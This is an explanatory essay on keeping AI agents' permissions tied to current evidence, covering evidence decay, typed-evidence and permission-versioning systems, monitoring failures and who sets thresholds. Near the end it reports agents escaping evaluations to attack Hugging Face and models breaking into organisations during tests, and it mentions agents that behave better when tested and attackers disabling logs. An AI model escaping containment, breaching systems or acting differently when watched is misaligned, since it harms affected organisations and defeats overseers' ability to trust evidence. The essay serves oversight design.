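Giving recent violations more weight than old ones makes sense. But the length of the window has nothing to do with safety, and a company could lengthen it to improve its score. The output works better as an alarm than as an estimate of probability.

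Some of the details make the belief too high. The software counts a frame with no cones as a success, so a drive along an empty road raises belief that the detector finds cones. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, although the claim rests on tests in which it missed 4%. The initial belief is 0.956, the share of cones the detector found in those tests, whatever share the claim requires. With 2,440 cones, the tests would be overwhelming evidence that the detector finds at least 90% of them, and equally strong evidence that it finds less than 99%.

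The indicator also needs the true number of cones, which the simulator supplies and a real road doesn't.

### How fast does evidence decay?

Herd and Heinemann suggest letting uncertainty grow over time when no fresh evidence arrives, but leave the details to future work. Anyone who does this has to choose a rate. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, argue that companies should recertify an AI system when its evidence has decayed too far, and not on fixed calendar dates. They illustrate the decay with an exponential curve:

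C(t) = C₀ × e^(−λ(t − t₀)),

where C₀ is the confidence at time t₀ and λ is the decay rate. Confidence here means how well the evidence supports a decision, such as keeping the agent in use. When it falls below a threshold that the company set in advance, the decision needs new evidence.

The curve falls towards zero, but Srivastava and Sah explain that confidence should fall to the level justified without any evidence. Subjective logic fits that description better because, as r shrinks, uncertainty approaches 1 and the opinion returns to its starting point.

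Srivastava and Sah recommend estimating λ from data but don't describe a procedure. A company could recheck old findings to see how many still hold. Suppose it repeats 40 checks from three months ago and gets the same result in 36. Then e^(−3λ) = 0.9, so λ is about 0.035 per month, and confidence would fall from 95% to 80% in about five months. But with only 40 checks, the share of findings that still hold could be anywhere from 76% to 97%. Recertification could then be due in anywhere from two to eighteen months, a range so wide that the estimate is hardly more useful than a fixed schedule.

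A smooth curve also doesn't fit many of the changes that matter. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that companies often build on language models that somebody else maintains and may update without notice, so they can't freeze the system they assessed. After an update, evidence about the old model may lose most of its value at once. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge in a footnote that decay is often abrupt and that they use the curve only as a heuristic.

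The exponential is well justified when invalidating changes happen at random at a constant rate λ, because the chance that none has happened by time t is then exactly e^(−λt). If a vendor silently replaces the model at random, every three months on average, a customer can be 72% sure after one month that the old evidence still applies, and 37% sure after three. The customer could estimate λ from the vendor's release history. A customer who can see the version number doesn't need this curve, because the value of the evidence holds until the number changes and then drops suddenly.

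A company could combine gradual and sudden losses:

effective r = r × k × 2^(−t/T),

where T is the half-life for slow changes, such as staff turnover, and k is the share of the evidence that carries over after a known update. With T = 90 days, the 98 checks from the audit are worth about 69 after 45 days, and belief is 0.972. If the vendor then replaces the model and the company decides that only a tenth of the evidence carries over, belief falls to 0.776 the same day and uncertainty rises from 0.028 to 0.224. That tenth is still a judgement, but at least the company makes it openly and at the right moment.

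Confidence should fall at different rates for different kinds of evidence about the same system. Tests of the fixed program that checks dates don't become weaker evidence just because six months have passed, but evidence about how carefully people read drafts may be out of date within weeks.

### Evidence that volume cannot replace

Any method that adds up observations can reduce uncertainty almost to zero even when none of the observations test the claim. For example, the email company could collect 10,000 approval entries without testing whether the approvers read anything.

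*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) closes this loophole with typed evidence. VeriWeave is software that decides whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action. For each kind of action, a policy lists the required types of evidence. Before an agent changes a company's live software, for instance, the policy may require an approved change ticket, test results, and a plan for undoing the change. The requirement is met only if there is at least one acceptable item of every type, so no number of weak documents can replace a missing change ticket.

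VeriWeave accepts an item of evidence if it comes from a source with authority, is current, has a valid signature, and doesn't contradict other evidence. If a required type of evidence is missing or stale, VeriWeave treats this as uncertainty and sends the action to a person for review. It refuses an action outright only when a rule prohibits it.

On 60,000 artificial cases, VeriWeave never allowed an action that it should have stopped. Without the evidence requirement, it wrongly allowed actions in 29% of all cases. The benchmark's correct answers follow the same evidence rules that the software enforces, which makes these results less impressive. Removing only the check for contradictions led to wrong permissions in just 0.08% of cases, so the benchmark provides little information about conflicting evidence.

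A further test used 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, which two people judged independently. They agreed on every case and would have allowed 80 of the actions. VeriWeave sent 30 of those 80 to review. It wrongly allowed none of the other 70, but by the rule of three, finding no errors in 70 cases is still compatible with an error rate of about 4%. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose language model, also wrongly allowed none and agreed with the two people on 146 cases, compared with 120 for VeriWeave. VeriWeave's strict approach therefore delayed more than a third of the acceptable actions without a measurable gain in safety on this set. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues argue that VeriWeave gives the same answer every time and that anyone can replay its decisions, which is an advantage for an auditor.

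For the claim about email reviews, a company could require approval entries, a matching record from the mail gateway, and a recent test with planted errors. More approval entries would then not make up for a missing test. Someone still has to write the list of required evidence, and VeriWeave can't require a type of evidence that its policy doesn't mention.

### Are confidence numbers worth calculating?

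In the best-known critique, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods for calculating confidence. They reproduced the published example for ten. For nine of the twelve, they found a case in which the method gave an implausible result, often by slightly changing the original example. Only two methods came with any empirical assessment, and the main support for the rest was an example with a plausible answer.

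One of the nine, by Denney, Pai and Habli, computes confidence in a claim as a weighted average. In its example, confidence that a computation is correct is the average of confidence in the specification and confidence in a proof that the software meets it. With equal weights, a perfect proof and a specification that is certainly wrong give 50% confidence that the computation is correct. That is too high, because proving that software meets a wrong specification gives no reason to believe its computation is correct.

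A method that sometimes fails could still beat the alternatives on average, but Graydon and Holloway argue that showing this would take controlled experiments or historical studies. They don't claim that unaided judgement is better.

Many of the inputs are also arbitrary. The 2 in subjective logic is a convention. If a cautious analyst used 10 instead, the 98 clean checks would give a belief of 0.907 instead of 0.980. Readers who see a confidence of 0.907 in a report may assume that someone measured it. Srivastava and Sah give the example of two organisations that both report 95% confidence, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 65%. VeriWeave's score for the quality of evidence separates good items from bad ones well, but on average it differs from the true frequency by about 23 percentage points. VeriWeave therefore uses the score only to accept or reject evidence, not as a probability.

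*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defends a limited role for probabilities. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then look for defeaters (specific reasons it might fail), and then assign probabilities to the doubts that remain. Assessors following this order would treat the faulty specification as a defeater before assigning any probabilities, so they would not average it with the proof.

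They are frank about the failure of their own earlier formulas. One multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims. With twenty independent claims at 95% each, that gives

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

The other formula, for claims that may be related, added up the doubts, so twenty doubts of 5% left no confidence. Neither formula accounts for why an argument has several parts. If each claim covers a different danger, all of them must hold, so more claims mean more ways to fail. But if two claims support the same conclusion by different methods, such as testing and code analysis, the second should raise confidence. The new method uses different formulas for these cases. Bloomfield and Rushby show that it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, which is progress but isn't the experimental evidence the critics asked for.

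Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate false precision with the Challenger space shuttle, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which they also cite, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. In an earlier version of their approach, described in *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, assessors use the numbers to find the weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments, but the numbers don't determine the overall decision. This use is easier to defend, because a ranking can be right even if every figure is somewhat off.

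A company can also use levels instead of numbers, as long as it defines each one by conditions that an outsider can check. For the claim that a person properly reviews every external email, the levels might be:

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Current | At least 50 random checks in the past 30 days, on the present version, with no failures |
| Ageing | The last such set of checks is 31 to 90 days old, and nothing important has changed |
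| Unknown | The checks are older, the model or the agent's work has changed, or records are missing |
| Disputed | Two records disagree, and nobody has found out why |
| Contradicted | A check found an unreviewed email, and the company hasn't yet fixed the cause and tested the fix |

If more than one condition applies, the lowest applicable row in the table should determine the status, so that recent checks can't hide a known violation. The limits of 50 checks and 30 days are as arbitrary as a decay rate, but a customer can read them and object. By the rule of three, even a "current" status is compatible with up to about 6% of emails going out unreviewed.

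## What should change when confidence falls?

Suppose the vendor replaces the email agent's model in October. The March audit covered the old model, so the company no longer knows whether a person properly reviews every external email. Until someone repeats the audit, the company has to decide what to tell customers and what to let the agent do.

| Response | For the email agent | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
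|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller public claim | The company cites the March audit with its date and the model it covered | Customers may prefer a competitor that claims more | The agent sends emails as before |
| Narrower permissions | The agent may change delivery dates but not cancel orders | Staff handle cancellations by hand | Mistakes in the emails it still sends |
| More human approval | A second person approves each draft | At one minute each, 1,000 emails a day take almost 17 hours | People may approve without reading |
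| Stop | The agent sends nothing | Suppliers wait, or staff do all the work | Whatever caused the doubt |

The company will often need to both restrict the agent, to protect suppliers from bad emails, and narrow its claim, to correct what it has already told customers. Narrowing the claim can be as easy as replacing "A person approves every external email" with "In March, an auditor checked 98 emails and found that a person had reviewed each one", which stays true however old the audit gets.

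Requiring more approvals can make things worse if the doubt is about the reviewers. If they miss errors because they have too many drafts to read, sending them more will probably make them miss a larger share. Stopping the agent also stops the real sessions that could show whether the new model works, although shadow mode can replace some of them.

### Tying permissions to current evidence

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that adjusts an agent's permissions when the evidence behind them changes. Ordinary access control checks whether an agent has permission to act. This design, ACCA for short, also checks whether the evidence that justified the permission still applies. It works in five steps:

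1. Whoever is responsible for the agent sets a ceiling, the most the agent may ever do. Good evidence can't raise the ceiling.
2. The software checks whether each piece of evidence is valid (authentic and not expired, for example) and whether it is applicable, meaning that current conditions match those under which it supports a claim.
3. Evidence that passes both checks can support claims, such as "the model has passed its tests".
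4. A policy turns the supported claims into permissions below the ceiling. These include which actions the agent may take, up to what value, and with whose approval.
5. Whenever the permissions change, a version number goes up. Each approved action carries the number that was current when it received approval, and the software refuses the action if the number is out of date.

A test of the email agent's old model remains valid after the update, because the test took place and nobody has altered the result. But it may not apply to the new model. ACCA can therefore cut the agent's permissions even if nobody has shown that the new model is worse.

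The version number keeps an order from being sent on an outdated approval. An order approved under version 41 may still be in a queue when the permissions shrink and the version becomes 42. Because the version has changed, the order needs a new approval under the current permissions. Without the number, the program that empties the queue would treat the order as approved and send it.

Sometimes the approval for a single action lapses while the agent's general permissions stay the same. For example, a compliance officer might withdraw clearance for one $8,000 order even though the agent may still place orders of up to $10,000. Shajari describes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it.

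Shajari lists three possible responses for agents that change themselves by learning, and these would also suit a vendor's update. The company can suspend important permissions until it has new evidence, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep them all if the old evidence explicitly covers this kind of change. The email company could reasonably choose the second option. Its tests of the program that checks delivery dates still apply, so the agent could keep changing dates while staff take over cancellations.

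### A trading agent loses live trading

Shajari tested the design on a trading agent built from the open-source project AI Hedge Fund, with a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order. One piece of evidence, E-17, supported claims about the agent's model and strategy. It applied only if the evaluation had covered the current market condition, the market data was at most 30 seconds old, and the agent was running the tested model.

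The agent could trade live by itself only if those two claims and seven others held, including that the broker's service and the monitoring were working. In the main scenario, the market entered a condition that the evaluation hadn't covered and later returned to normal.

| Market condition | Evidence E-17 | What the agent may do | Largest order | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the evaluation | Valid and applicable | Trade live by itself | $10,000 | 1 |
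| Not covered | Valid but not applicable | Analyse, recommend and propose simulated orders | $1,000 | 2 |
| Covered again | Valid and applicable | Trade live by itself again | Restored | 3 |

The agent had the same model, instructions, tools and credentials throughout. After the cut, it could only propose orders, and a person or a separate process had to release them.

The scenario doesn't measure the risk that the restriction itself creates. An agent that can only make proposals presumably can't cancel an order it placed earlier or sell a falling share, which may be what its owner most wants during a crash. ACCA sets permissions for each kind of action separately, so a policy could block new purchases and still allow cancellations, provided someone plans for this before the crash.

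### What the scenario tests covered

In other scenarios, the software refused an options trade, which was outside the agent's permitted range, and a type of trade that nobody had listed. It reduced the agent's permissions when a less-tested model replaced the old one. When someone changed a dashboard's colour theme, it correctly left the permissions and the version number unchanged. After the permissions had moved to version 2, it refused an approval from version 1 before anything reached the simulated broker.

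All 93 of the project's automated tests passed, 48 of them on the trading setup. They show that the software follows its own rules. Shajari is frank about what they don't show:

- The tests fed each change directly to the software, so they don't show whether a monitor would notice a real market disruption in time. Until someone observes a change, the old permissions and version number stay in force.
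- The broker was simulated. A new version number can't recall an order that a real broker has already accepted.
- The tests didn't measure how often the software would interrupt legitimate work, or compare it with a well-built alternative.
- Nobody has shown that the list of dependencies is complete. If a condition is missing from E-17's list, a change in that condition won't affect the agent's permissions.

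Shajari designed the framework, the software and the scenarios, and has patents pending on related ideas. The design doesn't account for an agent that recognises tests and behaves better during them, so evidence about such an agent could pass both checks and still be wrong.

In a related setup for security work, recalculating the permissions took less than four microseconds. That figure excludes collecting the evidence, which probably takes most of the time. A company could update its agent's permissions thousands of times a second while basing them on only one audit a year.

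### When telemetry goes missing

Monitoring software usually raises an alert when something happens, so a crashed monitor produces no alerts, and its dashboard looks the same as it would if the agent were behaving well.

Suppose a working monitor raises an alert for 90% of serious problems and never raises a false one. A day without alerts is ten times as likely if there was no serious problem as if there was one. If there is also an independent 5% chance that the monitor has stopped, the ratio falls to about seven. If the monitor has certainly stopped, the ratio is one, and the lack of alerts isn't evidence about whether there was a serious problem. Engineers therefore have monitors send a "heartbeat", a short message at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, and a missing heartbeat triggers an alert.

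The company must also decide what the system may do while readings are missing. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes a design for data centres where software controls power, cooling and computing work. The software certifies how fresh its readings are, and a partial outage must lead to "conservative, bounded responses". If no action satisfies all the limits, the software shows a human operator how they conflict, and the operator decides which limit to relax.

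For a physical quantity, the response can become stricter as the gap in readings grows. Suppose a temperature sensor fails when the room is at 24 °C, the room can warm by at most 0.2 °C a minute, and the limit is 27 °C. At first, the software can use the last reading with a margin of error that widens every minute. Before moving more work into the room, it can assume the worst case, which is 25 °C after five minutes. After 15 minutes the worst case reaches 27 °C, and the software must postpone any action that could add heat.

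This works because temperature changes slowly and within known limits. But if the approval log fails, nobody can estimate from the last entry whether a person has approved the next email. Assuming the worst means treating the email as unapproved, so the software has to hold it or ask a person.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that checks each action an agent proposes and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. If the checker fails, for instance because it can't reach the language model it consults, it must default to "review" with a confidence score of at most 0.3. The action then waits for a person or a second set of rules. Thirteen automated tests check that a failure doesn't result in permission to act.

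This is a sensible default for actions that are hard to undo, but it only helps if the action reaches the checker and a reviewer is available. ACCA has a stricter default for some actions. If the software can't confirm the current version number in time, it rejects the action or requires a completely new authorisation.

These defaults mean that a logging fault can halt a useful service even though the agent is working perfectly. Suppose the email agent's log fails for an hour in which the agent would send 100 emails, and delaying them costs $2 each, or $200. If up to 3 in 10,000 emails contain a wrong date and each mistake costs $500, letting the agent continue has an expected cost of at most

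100 × 0.0003 × $500 = $15.

On these figures, the company should let the date changes go out. Confidential attachments are different, because an attacker who wants to steal files has a reason to disable the log first. If one log failure in 100 is due to an attacker, who then has a one in ten chance of a theft that costs $1 million, the expected loss is

0.01 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $1,000.

That is five times the cost of delaying every email, so the company should at least hold the attachments. Most companies won't know these probabilities well, but even rough figures show that one rule for all missing telemetry is likely to be too strict for some actions and too loose for others. A company can also avoid many of these decisions by having the agent's software store log entries locally until the main log recovers.

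A strict default that stops the agent when records are missing also lets an attacker disrupt the company by disabling the log. Shajari describes a similar "authority-denial attack", in which someone provokes bad-looking evidence so that the software keeps cutting the agent's permissions. Requiring a second source before acting on ambiguous evidence would make this harder, but it would also delay the response to a real problem.

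### Restricting quickly and restoring slowly

In the trading scenario, the agent regained its permissions when the market returned to a condition that the evaluation had covered. If the market crossed that boundary every few minutes, the agent would lose and regain its permissions just as often. Each change would cancel pending approvals, because an order approved under version 1 is out of date under version 3, even if both versions grant the same permissions.

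Shajari suggests that permissions may need to fall faster than they rise, and that a waiting period could reduce such switching, but the tests don't include one. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual book about companies' computer systems, also connects stable switching to "dwell time", the time a system stays in one state before changing to another. The book reports no measurements.

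The email company can work out the effect for its own test of reviewers. Suppose it plants 50 errors among the drafts each week and restricts the agent as soon as reviewers catch fewer than 40. It could lift the restriction after one successful week or wait for four in a row.

| Reviewers' true catch rate | Time with full permissions if one pass is enough | Changes per year | Time with full permissions if four passes are needed | Changes per year |
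|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1 | 96% | 1 |
| 80% | 58% | 25 | 12% | 5 |
| 70% | 8% | 8 | Almost none | Almost none |

Reviewers with a true catch rate of 80% are exactly at the required level, so whether they pass is a matter of chance. If one pass is enough, the agent's permissions change about every two weeks even though the quality of review stays the same. The four-week rule prevents most of these changes, but it also makes the requirement much stricter. The agent would be restricted 88% of the time even with reviewers at the required level. A company that adds a waiting period should therefore check whether it still wants the same threshold.

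Setting a higher threshold for restoring permissions than for cutting them (hysteresis) has a similar effect. If the company restricts the agent below 40 and restores its permissions at 45 or more, the agent has full permissions about 10% of the time when reviewers have an 80% catch rate, and about 98% of the time when they have a 90% catch rate.

The four-week rule works because the company runs four more tests in that time. If it only switched the agent off for a month, it would learn nothing new about the agent, and its existing evidence would be a month older. Shajari instead suggests restoring permissions in stages, beginning with small, closely monitored and preferably reversible actions. Success in a simulation may justify the first stage but not full permissions. For example, a trading agent that does well with simulated money hasn't shown how it copes when its own orders move the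 market.

Restricting an AI system as soon as confidence falls makes sense when wrongly permitting an action does more harm than wrongly blocking it, but sometimes the reverse is true. If a hospital switches off a sepsis-warning model whenever its measured accuracy dips, patients may die because no alert arrived. The dip may not mean the model has got worse, because treatment prompted by the alerts can also lower measured accuracy. Such a hospital may do better to keep the alerts running while it investigates.

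### Pausing and resuming in 2026

OpenAI's response to the agents that later attacked Hugging Face shows how resuming quickly can fail. OpenAI closed the security gaps it knew about and resumed the evaluations two days later, but agents were back on the internet that night. Before resuming, OpenAI needed to know whether agents could still get out by any route, including ones it didn't know about. A trial run with a few closely watched agents would have tested that more directly, though agents might have needed longer than the trial to find a way out.

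Under OpenAI's new rule, responders pause a run after 30 minutes of doubt, so staff no longer need to prove that something is wrong before stopping the run.

Anthropic also stopped some of its work after finding that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, reports that the company temporarily halted training, strengthened security protocols and made organisational changes. Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reports that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

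The OECD summary doesn't say what evidence ended the halt. New protocols are a reason to expect fewer breaches, but adopting them doesn't show that they work. For the misconfigured tests, a more direct condition for resuming would be that someone tries to reach the internet from inside each test environment and fails, a check that an outsider could repeat.

### Who should set the thresholds?

In one of Shajari's scenarios, two policies had the same evidence and the same ceiling. When the market changed, the cautious policy ended live trading and limited the agent to proposals of up to $1,000. The other let the agent keep trading live on its own, up to $5,000. More evidence about the agent wouldn't show which policy is right, because the policies differ in how much risk someone is willing to accept.

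The person who sets the threshold often isn't the one who would suffer the loss. If the email company sets a loose threshold, its suppliers receive the wrong dates. ACCA lets a policy combine requirements from several sources, including the agent's owner, the organisation, regulators, and whoever owns the resources the agent uses. But a supplier would have a say only if one of those parties gave it one, perhaps in a contract. At a minimum, the team that runs the agent shouldn't set its own thresholds, especially if its bonus depends on keeping the agent in use.

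Fixing thresholds in advance protects them from pressure. After a breach, the people in charge can always find a reason not to count it, and a customer who never saw the threshold can't object. Denney and Pai's "practical drift" works this way, with each exception making the next one easier. A fixed rule also helps the person on call at night, who may not want to stop an expensive run on their own judgement.

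There is also a good case for discretion. Nobody has the data to set most of these thresholds well. Goujon's book includes plans for rules on when to involve a person, based on the risk level and the amount at stake, but leaves their calibration to future work. If a limit were as strict as the one in Denney and Pai's aircraft example, stopping automatically at every breach would make a system almost useless, even if its safeguards worked as well as ever. Stopping some tasks halfway, such as moving a database, could also be dangerous.

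A company can make it easier to restrict an agent than to keep it running. Anyone on call could restrict the agent immediately, without permission. Keeping it running past a threshold would require approval from a named person outside the team, a written reason and an expiry date, after which the restriction applies automatically. The company would then have a record of its exceptions. If that person overrides the same threshold nine times in ten, the threshold may be too strict, or the company may have stopped taking it seriously. To find out which, someone has to check what the agent did after each override.
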